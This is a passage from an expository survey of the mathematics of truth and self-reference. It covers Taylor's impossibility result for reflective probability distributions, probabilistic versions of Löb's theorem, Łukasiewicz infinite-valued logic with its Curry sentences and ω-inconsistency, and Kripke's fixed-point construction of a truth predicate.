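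### Taylor's impossibility result

Jessica Taylor proved that no coherent P that satisfies outer reflection gives positive probability to the statement that Pr is coherent and satisfies inner reflection. Researchers already knew that the two principles could not both hold with certainty, but Taylor's result is stronger because it rules out any positive probability, however small.

Let R be the sentence "Pr is coherent, and IR". Suppose that P is coherent, satisfies outer reflection, and gives R positive probability.

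1. Consider any model in which T and R hold, and suppose that Pr(⌜H⌝) < 1 there.
2. By IR, Pr gives the value 1 to the sentence "−1 < Pr(⌜H⌝) < 1".
3. H follows from that sentence in T. Since Pr is coherent in this model, Pr(⌜H⌝) = 1, which contradicts step 1.
4. So Pr(⌜H⌝) = 1 in every such model, and H is false there.
5. These models have positive total weight, so P(H) < 1.
6. By outer reflection, "Pr(⌜H⌝) < 1" has probability 1. This sentence is equivalent to H, so P(H) = 1, which contradicts step 5.

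The first four steps repeat Armstrong's argument, which now works because R supplies the general law that the system could not prove. Taylor's proof needs only the sentence H, while the argument with N needs a different liar sentence for each p but not the assumption about coherence.

The result ended a plan by Taylor, Christiano and Fallenstein, who had been looking for a probabilistic logic that could reason about reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. They hoped the logic would indirectly give its own reflection principle some positive probability, however small. Conditioning on the principle repeatedly would then produce a distribution with more confidence in itself. But the principle has probability 0, and conditioning on a sentence means dividing by its probability, so the plan cannot work.

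The distribution can believe that it is coherent. Taylor stated, without writing out a proof, that some P satisfies outer reflection and gives probability 1 to the statement that Pr is coherent. For many theories this follows from Fallenstein's condition for axioms that contain Pr. Suppose T has a model with the standard natural numbers and all the real numbers. For any coherent P that gives T probability 1, we can interpret Pr in this model as P. The axiom "Pr is coherent" then holds, and so do all the true open-interval statements about P. The axiom therefore meets the condition, and the existence proof still works when we add it.

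### Inner reflection alone

Taylor also reported that if we drop outer reflection, some coherent P gives probability 1 to both parts of R, and noted that nobody had written up this result either. It too follows from the existence theorem if T has a model of the kind just described.

Let Q be a reflectively consistent distribution, and let P put all its weight on the model in which Pr is interpreted as Q. IR holds in this model because there it means that Q satisfies outer reflection. "Pr is coherent" holds because Q is coherent. So P gives R probability 1.

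But this P is certain of the accuracy of a different function, Q. Since Q(H) = 1, "Pr(⌜H⌝) < 1" is false in the model, so P(H) = 0 even though P gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜H⌝) = 1". A claim to have built a system that is certain of its own reflection principle is therefore worth little until someone checks that Pr matches the function that gives the principle its probability.

### Looking for a probabilistic Löb theorem

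In classical logic, Löb's theorem limits how far a theory can trust its own proofs. The usual proof of the theorem needs only three facts about provability, known as the Hilbert–Bernays derivation conditions. Maurmann and Armstrong each tried replacing "provable" with "has high probability" to see how much of the proof still worked. Maurmann, in *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, stated the conditions as facts about the probability distribution P, while Armstrong stated them as sentences that the system itself should prove or give probability 1.

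| Provability | Fact about P | Sentence with probability 1, for any b, c > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| If T proves A, then T proves □A | If T proves A, then P(A) = 1 | "Pr(⌜A⌝) ≥ 1 − c", if P(A) = 1 |
| T proves □A → □□A | If P(A) > a, then "Pr(⌜A⌝) > a" has probability 1 | "If Pr(⌜A⌝) ≥ 1 − a, then Pr(⌜Pr(⌜A⌝) ≥ 1 − a − b⌝) ≥ 1 − c" |
| T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | If P(A → B) > 1 − a and P(A) > 1 − b, then P(B) > 1 − a − b | "If Pr(⌜A → B⌝) ≥ 1 − a and Pr(⌜A⌝) ≥ 1 − b, then Pr(⌜B⌝) ≥ 1 − a − b" |

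Every entry holds for a reflectively consistent P, though the one at the bottom right also requires P to give probability 1 to "Pr is coherent". In the middle row, the second column is outer reflection, and the third adds a margin b, which can be as small as we like but not 0. For the liar G, "Pr(⌜G⌝) ≥ 0.3" has probability 0.7. Where this sentence holds, Pr gives it a value close to 0.7, but without the margin the condition would require a value close to 1.

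Armstrong found that this margin is what stops the classical proof. Suppose the system proves "if Pr(⌜Q⌝) ≥ 0.9, then Q" for some sentence Q. Following Löb, let L be equivalent to "if Pr(⌜L⌝) ≥ 0.95, then Q". Suppose Pr(⌜L⌝) ≥ 0.96. By the second condition, Pr then gives a value of at least 0.99 to "Pr(⌜L⌝) ≥ 0.95". By the third, combining this with L itself gives Q a value of at least 0.94, after another 0.01 for the value of the equivalence that defines L. That is above 0.9, so Q follows. The system has therefore proved

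$$\text{if } \mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner L\urcorner) \ge 0.96, \text{ then } Q.$$

But L has 0.95 where this has 0.96. If the numbers were equal, the system would have proved L, and Q would follow in two more steps. A smaller margin brings the numbers closer, but Pr(⌜L⌝) can always fall between them.

The probabilistic version of Löb's theorem is false for these distributions, which settles a point a commenter raised with Armstrong, that the failure of one proof doesn't rule out another. Let Q be 0=1. Since P(0=1) = 0, outer reflection gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜0=1⌝) < 0.9". The conditional "if Pr(⌜0=1⌝) ≥ 0.9, then 0=1" then has probability 1, because its "if" part has probability 0. The theorem would imply that 0=1 also has probability 1, which is false. The same counterexample works for any threshold above 0.

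Armstrong thought his counterexample ruled out every version except the one with the premise "if Pr(⌜Q⌝) > 0, then Q". This did not trouble him, since nearly every sentence has positive probability if Pr is only an approximation. But a P that gives probability 1 to its own coherence also gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜0=1⌝) = 0", so 0=1 is a counterexample to this version too.

Maurmann had another reason to expect the theorem to fail. By the converse of outer reflection, if "Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≥ a" has positive probability, then P(φ) ≥ a. Löb's theorem restricts this kind of self-trust in classical logic, so either a probabilistic Löb theorem had to be false or the existence proof contained a mistake, and Maurmann had checked the existence proof. However, this self-trust is a fact about P, and P does not give probability 1 to all the sentences in its own language that express it.

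### Accuracy on average

One can try to get around Taylor's result by weakening what "accurate" means. Christiano asked whether a distribution P could satisfy an averaging principle and also give that principle probability 1. The principle requires the average of Pr(⌜φ⌝) over the models, weighted by P's measure, to equal P(φ). If P(φ) = 0.5, outer reflection requires Pr(⌜φ⌝) to be infinitesimally close to 0.5 in nearly all models, but the averaging principle also allows 0.3 in half of them and 0.7 in the other half.

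There is a written proof that this is possible for a certain class of definable quantities, but its author posted it as unvetted after Sam Eisenstat found a significant gap in an earlier version. Like the 2013 proof, the new one uses Kakutani's theorem, which requires that every candidate F have some Q that describes it. With outer reflection, this requirement fails if Q must also give positive probability to "Pr is reflective", because a Q that describes an unreflective F exactly in nearly every model must give that sentence probability 0.

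Q has to match F only on average, so it can mix two other functions. Suppose a reflective distribution E gives φ probability 0.50, while the candidate F gives it 0.53. Let Pr be E in models with total weight 0.9, and in the rest let it be a second function that gives φ the value 0.80. The average is 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.53, and Q gives "Pr is reflective" a probability of at least 0.9. The second function may need values above 1 or below 0, so the base theory must allow them. The proof requires the probability of "Pr is reflective" to approach 1 as F approaches the set of reflective distributions. A fixed point is reflective, so it gives "Pr is reflective" probability 1.

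### Allowing an error of fixed size

The other way to weaken inner reflection is to keep its form and allow a finite error ε. A commenter on Taylor's post suggested that P might give probability 1 to

$$\text{if } a < \mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) < b, \text{ then } \mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner a - \varepsilon < \mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) < b + \varepsilon\urcorner) = 1.$$

Fallenstein replied that the conditional follows from outer reflection if we replace "= 1" with "> 1 − ε", and wrote out the proof. Suppose the conditional has probability below 1 for some φ, a and b. Then there is a positive probability that a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b and Pr gives the wider statement, a − ε < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b + ε, a value of at most 1 − ε. By the converse of outer reflection, P(φ) lies between a and b inclusive, and so strictly between a − ε and b + ε. By outer reflection, the wider statement has probability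 1. By outer reflection again, the probability that Pr gives the wider statement a value above 1 − ε is also 1, which contradicts the positive probability that this value is at most 1 − ε.

This proves the principle separately for each choice of φ, a and b. Fallenstein said one would really like P to give probability 1 to a single sentence that covers all of them. The difference is large because the models are nonstandard. In them, "for all φ" also ranges over codes larger than every ordinary natural number, and outer reflection does not constrain the values that Pr takes there.

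Fallenstein thought Christiano had a proof that the single sentence is impossible for small enough ε, but did not remember the details. Christiano then outlined the idea of building a liar sentence from a Lipschitz function with no approximate fixed point. A function is Lipschitz if its output changes by at most some fixed multiple of the change in its input, and it has no approximate fixed point if it moves every input by at least some fixed distance.

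No such function exists on finitely many probabilities, but one does on infinitely many. Take a sequence $x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots$ of numbers between 0 and 1, and two rules:

- Each $x_{n+1}$ is $2x_n - \tfrac12$, cut off at 0 and 1. This doubles the distance from 1/2 at every step.
- $x_0$ is 1 if the least upper bound of the sequence is at most 0.6, and 0 if it is at least 0.9, and it falls steadily from 1 to 0 in between.

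No infinite sequence obeys both rules, even if we allow an error of 0.05 at every place. If some member is above 0.55, the doubling outweighs the errors, and the sequence climbs to at least 0.95. But then $x_0$ is at most 0.05, and so is every later member, which is a contradiction. If no member is above 0.55, then $x_0$ is at least 0.95, which is also a contradiction. A finite sequence can obey both rules exactly, because $x_0$ can be above 1/2 by a tiny amount that doubles until the last member is about 0.75, but an infinite sequence has no last member where the doubling can stop.

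To express this in sentences, let $X_{n+1}$ be equivalent to "my probability is below the value that the first rule gives for $X_n$", and define $X_0$ in the same way using the second rule. If Pr is coherent and the single sentence holds, Pr obeys the first rule to within a few times ε. The argument can fail at the second rule. If no member of the sequence is above 0.55, the argument works only if Pr gives a high value to "no member is above 0.6". The principle guarantees this only for each member separately, so Pr could still give a high value to "some member is above 0.6".

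Christiano suspected that the argument might rule out only a slightly stronger principle. He suggested that someone check it more carefully and write it up, to see where the loopholes were. Another commenter asked whether ε could vary with φ. The reply was that this might work, but there was no obvious rule for choosing ε for each φ.

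## Exact truth with degrees between 0 and 1: Łukasiewicz logic

The 2013 construction keeps classical logic and gives up an exact match between Pr and P. One can instead change the logic and keep the T-scheme exactly as Tarski stated it, for every sentence of the language. This is possible in a logic where sentences can be true to any degree between 0 and 1, but only over nonstandard numbers.

The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz introduced logics with more than two truth values to handle statements about future events that nothing has yet settled, not to handle the liar. He thought such statements are neither true nor false, and he gave them a third value. Smith (2010), in *Curry's paradox, Lukasiewicz, and Field*, finds it hard to justify the entry in Łukasiewicz's table that makes "if A, then B" true when A and B are both indeterminate. A theory of truth needs this entry, because without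 it the T-scheme sentence for an indeterminate sentence would not be true.

### The rules

In the version with infinitely many values, each sentence has a degree of truth, which can be any real number from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). A model satisfies a theory if all the theory's axioms have degree 1 in it. If φ has degree x and ψ has degree y, compound sentences have these degrees:

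| Sentence | Degree |
|---|---|
| ¬φ | 1 − x |
| φ → ψ | the smaller of 1 and 1 − x + y |
| φ ↔ ψ | 1 − \|x − y\| |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of x and y |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of x and y |
| φ ⊗ ψ (strong conjunction) | the larger of 0 and x + y − 1 |
| for all n, φ(n) | the greatest lower bound of the degrees of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), … |
| for some n, φ(n) | the least upper bound of those degrees |

A conditional has degree 1 if its "then" part is at least as true as its "if" part. Otherwise its degree is 1 minus the difference between their degrees. A biconditional has degree 1 exactly when both sides have the same degree, so the T-scheme requires only that True(⌜φ⌝) always have the same degree as φ.

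The liar sentence λ is equivalent to ¬True(⌜λ⌝), so its degree x satisfies x = 1 − x, which gives x = 1/2. The sentence λ ↔ ¬λ, which is a contradiction in classical logic, has degree 1. The law of excluded middle fails, since λ ∨ ¬λ has degree 1/2.

Ordinary arithmetic is unaffected, because an equation between numbers has degree 0 or 1, and for these degrees the rules agree with the classical truth tables. Only sentences that contain True can have intermediate degrees. Restall's *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz's Infinitely Valued Logic* (1995, often cited as 1992) showed that Peano arithmetic formulated in this logic collapses into classical Peano arithmetic.

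### Curry's paradox

Let C be equivalent to "if C is true, then A", where A has degree a. The degree c of C must satisfy

$$c = \min(1,\ 1 - c + a),$$

and the only solution is c = (1 + a)/2. If A is 0=1, C has degree 1/2, and if A has degree 0.8, C has degree 0.9.

The classical argument uses an assumption twice, which amounts to inferring "if C, then A" from "if C, then (if C, then A)". Logicians call this step contraction. When A is 0=1, the premise has degree 1 and the conclusion has degree 1/2, so the step is invalid. Modus ponens remains valid, because if φ and φ → ψ both have degree 1, so does ψ.

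Longer Curry sentences show why the logic needs infinitely many degrees. Let ⊥ be an absurdity such as 0=1, and write φ →ⁿ ⊥ for the conditional with n copies of φ in front of ⊥. For example, φ →² ⊥ is "if φ, then (if φ, then ⊥)", and φ →⁰ ⊥ is just ⊥. Each copy of φ adds 1 − x to the degree until the total reaches 1, so φ →ⁿ ⊥ has degree

$$\min(1,\ n(1-x)).$$

A sentence Cₙ equivalent to "Cₙ →ⁿ ⊥" therefore has degree n/(n+1), which gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. If a logic has only the degrees 0, 1/m, 2/m, …, 1, none of them equals m/(m+1), so the sentence Cₘ makes the theory inconsistent. In *Curry's paradox and ω-inconsistency*, Bacon (2011) traces this family of paradoxes to a 1954 paper by Moh Shaw-Kwei.

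### Solving for many sentences at once

The T-scheme contains one equation for every sentence, and all the equations have to hold at once. *The liar paradox and fuzzy logic* (Hájek, Paris and Shepherdson, 2000) proves that they can. *Minutes* (Clemens, 2008), from a seminar at the University of Connecticut, sets out the main step, which begins with finitely many sentences ψ₁, …, ψₖ and the ordinary natural numbers.

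Choose any degrees x₁, …, xₖ. Let True have degree xᵢ for the code of ψᵢ, and degree 0 for every other number. The rules then determine the degree of every sentence, including ψ₁, …, ψₖ themselves. This gives a function that takes k numbers between 0 and 1 and returns k such numbers. A fixed point of the function is an assignment in which True(⌜ψᵢ⌝) and ψᵢ have the same degree for every i. Brouwer's theorem says that every continuous function from the k-dimensional cube to itself has a fixed point. (Kakutani's theorem extends it to set-valued functions.)

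The connectives are continuous, but the quantifiers need an argument, because a least upper bound of infinitely many continuous functions can be discontinuous. For example, the least upper bound of min(1, nx) over all n is 0 at x = 0 and 1 for every positive x. This cannot happen within a single formula. If each xᵢ changes by at most d, the degree of a formula in which True occurs m times changes by at most md, whichever numbers we substitute for its variables. The least upper and greatest lower bounds over those numbers therefore also change by at most md.

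So every finite part of the T-scheme has a model, and compactness extends this to the whole scheme. We list the T-scheme sentences, and for each N let $M_N$ be a model with the ordinary numbers that satisfies the first N of them. We combine these models into an ultrapower, the construction Fallenstein used to interpret Pr. The degrees in the ultrapower may be nonstandard, so we round each to the nearest real number. Because the rules are continuous, the rounded degrees still obey them. Each T-scheme sentence has degree 1 in all but finitely many of the $M_N$, so it has degree 1 in the result.

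All the $M_N$ have the ordinary numbers, so the final model satisfies every arithmetical sentence that is true in ℕ. The theory therefore proves no false arithmetical sentences. However, the final model includes nonstandard numbers, and no construction can avoid this.

### A sentence with no degree over the ordinary numbers

Let φ be equivalent to "for some n, φ →ⁿ ⊥ is true". Over the ordinary numbers, its degree x must satisfy

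$$x = \sup_n\, \min(1,\ n(1-x)).$$

If x = 1, every term on the right is 0, so the right side is 0. If x is below 1, then n(1 − x) is above 1 for large enough n, so the right side is 1. No x satisfies the equation, so no model with the ordinary numbers satisfies the full T-scheme.

Restall discovered the problem using a mirror image of φ, a sentence equivalent to "not all the repeated strong conjunctions of this sentence with itself are true". The strong conjunction of n copies of a sentence with degree x has degree 1 − min(1, n(1 − x)), so his sentence leads to the same equation.

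The finite models show how φ fits with the consistency proof. Suppose that True obeys the T-scheme for φ and for φ →ⁿ ⊥ up to n = 3, and has degree 0 for the longer conditionals. Then x = min(1, 3(1 − x)), so φ has degree 3/4 and the three conditionals have degrees 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. If the T-scheme holds up to n = N instead, φ has degree N/(N+1). In the ultrapower, a nonstandard number K takes the place of N, and φ has degree K/(K+1), which is infinitesimally below 1. The conditionals' degrees rise towards this value in steps of 1/(K+1). The sentence H, which is equivalent to "Pr(⌜H⌝) < 1", has the same type of solution when Pr takes nonstandard values.

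After rounding, φ has degree 1, while φ →ⁿ ⊥ has degree 0 for every ordinary n. The theory is therefore ω-inconsistent. It proves "for some n, φ →ⁿ ⊥ is true", although assuming φ →ⁿ ⊥ for any particular n leads to absurdity.

Barrio and Da Re, in *Truth without Standard Models*, argue that such a theory fails at its purpose. In every model, the n that makes "for some n, φ →ⁿ ⊥ is true" true is nonstandard. The conditional for that n has a nonstandard code, which isn't the code of any sentence. So in every model of the theory, True applies to something that isn't a sentence, and so does the formula that is supposed to pick out sentences. Barrio and Da Re accept that PA also has nonstandard models, but they object that adding a truth predicate has removed the standard one.

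Shunsuke Yatabe defends ω-inconsistent theories by connecting them with co-induction, which computer scientists use to define infinite objects such as endless streams of data. On his view, a truth predicate allows one to define sentences in this way, and nonstandard numbers are a natural consequence. Barrio and Da Re reply with a sentence equivalent to "however many times one puts 'it is true that' in front of this sentence, the result is true". Co-induction can define this sentence too, but PA together with the sentence has standard models. So the ability to define sentences by co-induction does not by itself explain the ω-inconsistency.

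### General laws about truth

For any two particular sentences φ and ψ, the T-scheme guarantees that True(⌜φ → ψ⌝) has the same degree as True(⌜φ⌝) → True(⌜ψ⌝). But Hájek and colleagues showed that adding laws of this kind for the connectives, stated for all sentences at once, makes the theory inconsistent. Clemens reports that they derive both a sentence and its negation. Smith points out that the result also assumes that induction covers formulas containing True.

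The sentence φ shows how the contradiction arises.

1. φ has degree 1, so True(⌜φ⌝) does too.
2. By the law for conditionals, "φ →ⁿ⁺¹ ⊥ is true" has the same degree as "if φ is true, then φ →ⁿ ⊥ is true". Since True(⌜φ⌝) has degree 1, this is the degree of "φ →ⁿ ⊥ is true".
3. For n = 0, that degree is 0, because ⊥ is false.
4. By induction, "φ →ⁿ ⊥ is true" has degree 0 for every n, including the nonstandard ones.
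5. So "for some n, φ →ⁿ ⊥ is true" has degree 0, and so does φ, which contradicts step 1.

Without the law, the degrees True assigns to nonstandard codes can change abruptly. In the ultrapower above, True assigns degree K/(K+1) to the conditional with K copies of φ and degree 0 to the one with K+1 copies.

Smith suggests that a defender could keep True out of induction. Induction should hold for every genuine property of numbers, but someone who thinks that "true" is only a device for asserting sentences indirectly can deny that it expresses such a property. Restricting induction in this way removes the contradiction but not the ω-inconsistency.

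Set theory in this logic has a similar problem. According to *On arithmetic in the Cantor-Łukasiewicz fuzzy set theory* (2005), naive set theory's unrestricted comprehension principle is consistent in Łukasiewicz logic. Russell's set then belongs to itself to degree 1/2, and Christiano hoped to give the same claim probability 1/2. But the theory becomes inconsistent if we also assume that it has natural numbers that satisfy a simple form of induction.

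### The rule that causes the trouble

Restall's proof uses the degrees themselves. Bacon derived the ω-inconsistency inside the theory and so identified the rules it depends on. His derivation of φ runs:

1. If φ is true, then for some n, φ →ⁿ ⊥ is true.
2. For some n, if φ is true, then φ →ⁿ ⊥ is true.
3. For some n, φ →ⁿ⁺¹ ⊥ is true.
4. Therefore φ.

Line 1 follows from the definition of φ. Line 3 follows from line 2 because φ → (φ →ⁿ ⊥) is the same formula as φ →ⁿ⁺¹ ⊥. For any n, ⊥ follows from φ and φ →ⁿ ⊥ by n uses of modus ponens.

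The crucial step is from line 1 to line 2, where "for some n" moves outside the conditional. This is valid in Łukasiewicz logic because the degree of a conditional increases continuously with the degree of its "then" part, so taking the least upper bound before or after forming the conditional gives the same result. The continuity that lets us use Brouwer's theorem therefore also produces the ω-inconsistency.

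Any logic for naive truth, where φ and True(⌜φ⌝) are always interchangeable, must reject this step to keep the ordinary numbers. Intuitionistic logic rejects it but accepts contraction, so Curry's paradox rules it out. Bacon describes two fairly strong parts of Łukasiewicz logic that don't prove the step. The first omits the axiom that for any two sentences, one implies the other. The second keeps this axiom but omits the rule that a double negation implies the original sentence.

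To show that the second logic doesn't prove the step, Bacon uses a conditional that has degree 1 if x ≤ y and degree y otherwise. This conditional is discontinuous, and no truth predicate can obey the T-scheme with it, because a sentence equivalent to "if this sentence is true, then ⊥" would have degree 1 if its degree were 0, and degree 0 if its degree were positive. So the example doesn't show that the logic can have a naive truth predicate, and Bacon left open whether either logic can have one over the ordinary numbers.

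Another option is to change the quantifiers. Fjellstad and Olsen (2020), in *IKT^ω and Łukasiewicz-models*, tried defining the degree of "for some n, ψ(n)" as the sum of the degrees of all its instances, cut off at 1. Let U be equivalent to "there is no n such that U is true", where n does not occur in "U is true". If U has a positive degree, infinitely many copies of it add up to at least 1, so U has degree 0. If U has degree 0, the sum is 0, so U has degree 1. No degree is therefore possible for U. Brouwer's theorem does not apply because the sum is discontinuous at 0. Fjellstad and Olsen derived the same contradiction in a formal theory by Elia Zardini that has quantifiers of this type, provided it treats a quantifier whose variable does not occur in the formula as ranging over infinitely many copies.

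### Degrees compared with probabilities

The liar has degree 1/2 here, and the probabilistic liar with threshold 1/2 has probability 1/2, but degrees and probabilities combine differently. The degree of a compound sentence depends only on the degrees of its parts, so if A and B each have degree 1/2, A ∧ B has degree 1/2 and A ⊗ B has degree 0. The probabilities of A and B do not determine the probability of their conjunction, but they do limit it. The Łukasiewicz rule for ∧ gives the largest value it can have, and the rule for ⊗ gives the smallest.

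| Sentence | Degree | Probability in a reflectively consistent P |
|---|---|---|
| Liar (threshold 1/2 for P) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The liar or its negation | 1/2 | 1 |
| Curry sentence for an A with value 0.8 (threshold 1/2 for P) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Truth-teller (threshold 1/2 for P) | Anything from 0 to 1 | 0, 1/2 or 1 |

The freedom in the last row is related to a familiar objection to degrees of truth. In *The Problem of Artificial Precision in Theories of Vagueness*, Marra (2013) discusses the complaint that nothing could determine whether a coat is red to degree 0.322 or 0.321. The liar's equation determines its degree, but the truth-teller's equation is x = x, so any choice is arbitrary. Systems of equations can also have less interesting solutions. In *Computation of Fuzzy Truth Values for The Liar and Related Self-Referential Systems*, Kehagias and Ezerides prove that if sentences refer to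 one another using only "and", "or" and "not", giving them all degree 1/2 satisfies the equations. This can fail when the sentences also use conditionals, since "if φ, then ψ" has degree 1 when both parts have degree 1/2.

The larger difference is that a language with Pr can contain sharp tests. The sentence "Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1/2", for example, is simply true or false in each model. Suppose we add to Łukasiewicz logic a test that returns degree 1 for sentences with degree below 1/2, and 0 for the rest. A sentence equivalent to the claim that it passes this test could have no degree, because it would have degree 1 if its degree were below 1/2 and degree 0 otherwise. A test for being completely true causes the same problem. A sentence equivalent to the claim that it fails that test would have degree 0 if its degree were 1, and degree 1 if its degree were lower.

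So the language cannot contain a predicate for complete truth, and a defender of the theory cannot say in the language that the liar is not completely true, even though the theory implies it. Continuous tests cause no such problem. For a test that falls linearly from 1 to 0 between the degrees 0.48 and 0.5, the corresponding liar has degree 25/51, or about 0.49.

A reflectively consistent P can allow the sharp test because it doesn't have to describe its own values exactly. Łukasiewicz logic can't allow it, because φ and True(⌜φ⌝) must have the same degree.

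### Field's defence

Hartry Field discusses this logic at length in *Saving Truth from Paradox* (2008). His case relies on a theorem about languages without quantifiers, which Smith presents. Given any classical model with the ordinary numbers for the part of the language without True, one can assign degrees to all sentences so that φ and True(⌜φ⌝) always have the same degree and every sentence without True keeps its classical truth value. This holds even if the language contains liars and Curry sentences.

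The theorem holds because, without quantifiers, the degree of each sentence depends directly on only finitely many others. For every N, we can solve the first N equations by Brouwer's theorem, and then choose a sequence of these solutions that converges on every sentence. Each equation is continuous and involves finitely many degrees, so it still holds in the limit. This argument fails for φ, because the quantifier "for some n" makes its degree depend on infinitely many others. The finite solutions give φ the degrees 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, with limit 1, while for each fixed n the degree of φ →ⁿ ⊥ tends to 0. In the limit, φ therefore has degree 1 although all of these conditionals have degree 0.

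Field thinks this shows how much one can keep. A speaker of such a language can replace φ by True(⌜φ⌝) anywhere, "if φ, then φ" always holds, and one method handles many different paradoxes. Smith objects that a solution that works only without the quantifiers "for all" and "for some" is of little use, like a treatment of the liar that fails when someone rephrases the liar. He also doubts that the intermediate degrees mean anything beyond their role in the algebra. Field concedes that this semantics is inadequate for languages with quantifiers, though he expected some of its features to carry over to better theories.

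Defenders also have to account for the reasoning they give up. Without contraction, a person who assumes φ, uses it twice and arrives at ψ has shown only "if φ, then (if φ, then ψ)", so she must keep count of how often she uses each assumption. She also can't refute a claim by showing that it implies its own negation, because λ → ¬λ has degree 1 and ¬λ only 1/2. Field's side can answer that all the classical rules still hold for sentences without True, so a mathematician who never talks about truth loses nothing. For sentences with True, though, no complete list of replacement rules exists. Goldstern (1997) determined in *The complexity of fuzzy logic* exactly how complex the set of valid formulas of Łukasiewicz predicate logic is, and his result implies that no algorithm can list them all.

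Field later built a different theory with a weaker and more complicated conditional. Barrio and Da Re note that this theory keeps the standard model of arithmetic.

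## Truth predicates in two-valued and partial logic: Kripke, KF and FS

Saul Kripke found a way to combine a single type-free truth predicate with the ordinary natural numbers, which is impossible in the Łukasiewicz theory. In his approach the only truth values are true and false, and some sentences, including the liar, have neither.

### Risky sentences

Suppose Jones says, "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false", and says nothing else about Watergate. Suppose also that Nixon says, "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true", and that exactly half of Nixon's other assertions about Watergate are false. Then Jones's sentence is true exactly if Nixon's sentence about Jones is false, and Nixon's sentence is true exactly if Jones's is true, so the two sentences together form a liar paradox.

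Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) uses this example to argue that form and meaning alone cannot identify the paradoxical sentences. Jones's sentence is an ordinary political remark, and it is paradoxical only if Nixon happens to have said certain things. Most of our statements about truth could turn out to be paradoxical in this way, so a theory of truth has to allow for that possibility.

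Tarski's hierarchy does not fit ordinary uses of "true" and "false" well. Suppose John Dean says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says that everything Dean says about Watergate is false. Each means to include the other's statement, but in the hierarchy a statement can only cover statements at lower levels, so at most one can succeed. We can often tell who is right. If Dean has also said something true about Watergate, Nixon's statement is false. If, in addition, everything else Nixon said about Watergate is false, Dean's statement is true. Kripke concluded that a statement's level should depend on the facts rather than on a subscript the speaker chooses in advance.

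To find out whether Dean's statement is true, we look at Nixon's statements, then at whatever statements those are about, and so on. If this process ends in sentences that don't mention truth, and these settle the question, the original sentence is *grounded*. The liar sentence λ and the truth-teller τ, a sentence equivalent to "τ is true", are ungrounded because each leads only back to itself.

### The construction

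The procedure starts from the sentences that don't mention truth. It keeps a list of true sentences and a list of false ones.

1. Start with both lists empty.
2. Evaluate every sentence. Equations between numbers have their usual truth values. True(⌜φ⌝) is true if φ is on the true list, false if φ is on the false list, and otherwise has no value. If a number is not the code of a sentence, True is false of it.
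3. Put every sentence that comes out true on the true list and every sentence that comes out false on the false list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. After infinitely many passes, merge all the lists so far and carry on from there.
5. Stop when a pass adds nothing.

For compound sentences, step 2 uses the strong Kleene rules, named after the logician Stephen Kleene:

| Sentence | True if | False if |
|---|---|---|
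| ¬φ | φ is false | φ is true |
| φ ∧ ψ | both are true | at least one is false |
| φ ∨ ψ | at least one is true | both are false |
| for all n, φ(n) | every φ(n) is true | some φ(n) is false |
| for some n, φ(n) | some φ(n) is true | every φ(n) is false |

In all other cases the sentence has no value. The conditional φ → ψ is short for ¬φ ∨ ψ. A compound can have a value even if one of its parts has none. For example, "0=0 or λ" is true.

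On the first pass, every sentence without the symbol True gets its usual truth value. On the second pass, "'0=0' is true" becomes true. Each additional "is true" takes one more pass, as the following table shows.

| Sentence | When it gets a value |
|---|---|
| 0=0 | Pass 1: true |
| "0=0" is true | Pass 2: true |
| "'0=0' is true" is true | Pass 3: true |
| However many times one adds "is true" to 0=0, the result is true | The first pass after all the finite ones: true |
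| The liar λ | Never |
| The truth-teller τ | Never |

The fourth row shows why the procedure has to continue into the transfinite. No finite pass makes every instance of that sentence true, but the merged list does.

Suppose Dean says that everything Nixon said is false, and Nixon says that everything Dean said is false. Suppose also that Dean has made one true statement that doesn't mention truth, and Nixon a false one. Kripke's construction then gives all four statements values in three passes. The first pass settles the two statements that don't mention truth. The second makes Nixon's statement about Dean false, because Dean's true statement gives it a false instance. The third makes Dean's statement about Nixon true, because everything Nixon said is now classed as false.

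The first pass assigns no value to True(⌜λ⌝), so ¬True(⌜λ⌝) has none either, and λ stays off both lists. The next pass starts from the same position, so λ never gets onto either list. τ is left off both lists too.

### Why the procedure stops

The procedure never has to take a sentence off a list, because adding sentences to the lists never changes the value of a sentence that is already true or false. This holds for True(⌜φ⌝) by definition, and each strong Kleene rule preserves it because no condition in the table requires a part to lack a value. An operation with this property is called monotone.

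The empty lists are contained in the lists after pass 1, so by monotonicity the lists after pass 1 are contained in those after pass 2, and so on. Each pass before the end adds at least one sentence, and there are only countably many sentences, so the procedure must stop after countably many passes. The final lists are a fixed point of the evaluation, so φ is on the true list exactly if True(⌜φ⌝) is, and similarly for the false list.

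Fitting (1986), in *Notes on the Mathematical Aspects of Kripke's Theory of Truth*, prefers a proof that doesn't count passes. Let Φ(X) be the result of evaluating with the pair of lists X, and let X be closed if Φ(X) is contained in X. The pair in which both lists contain every sentence is closed. Let C be the intersection of all closed pairs, taken separately for each list.

- C is contained in every closed X, so Φ(C) is contained in Φ(X), which is contained in X. Since this holds for every closed X, Φ(C) is contained in C, and C is closed.
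- By monotonicity, Φ(Φ(C)) is then contained in Φ(C), so Φ(C) is closed too. C is therefore contained in Φ(C).

So Φ(C) = C, and C is the smallest fixed point. Fitting credits the underlying fixed-point theorem to Bronisław Knaster and, in its general form, to Tarski. Unlike the theorems of Brouwer and Kakutani, it does not require continuity, so it still applies when the language has quantifiers over the ordinary numbers.

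There are other fixed points. If we start with τ on the true list, τ evaluates as true on the first pass, so it stays there and the procedure continues to a larger fixed point. Starting with τ on the false list also works. This fails for λ, which evaluates as false if it is on the true list. λ has no value in any fixed point where no sentence is on both lists.

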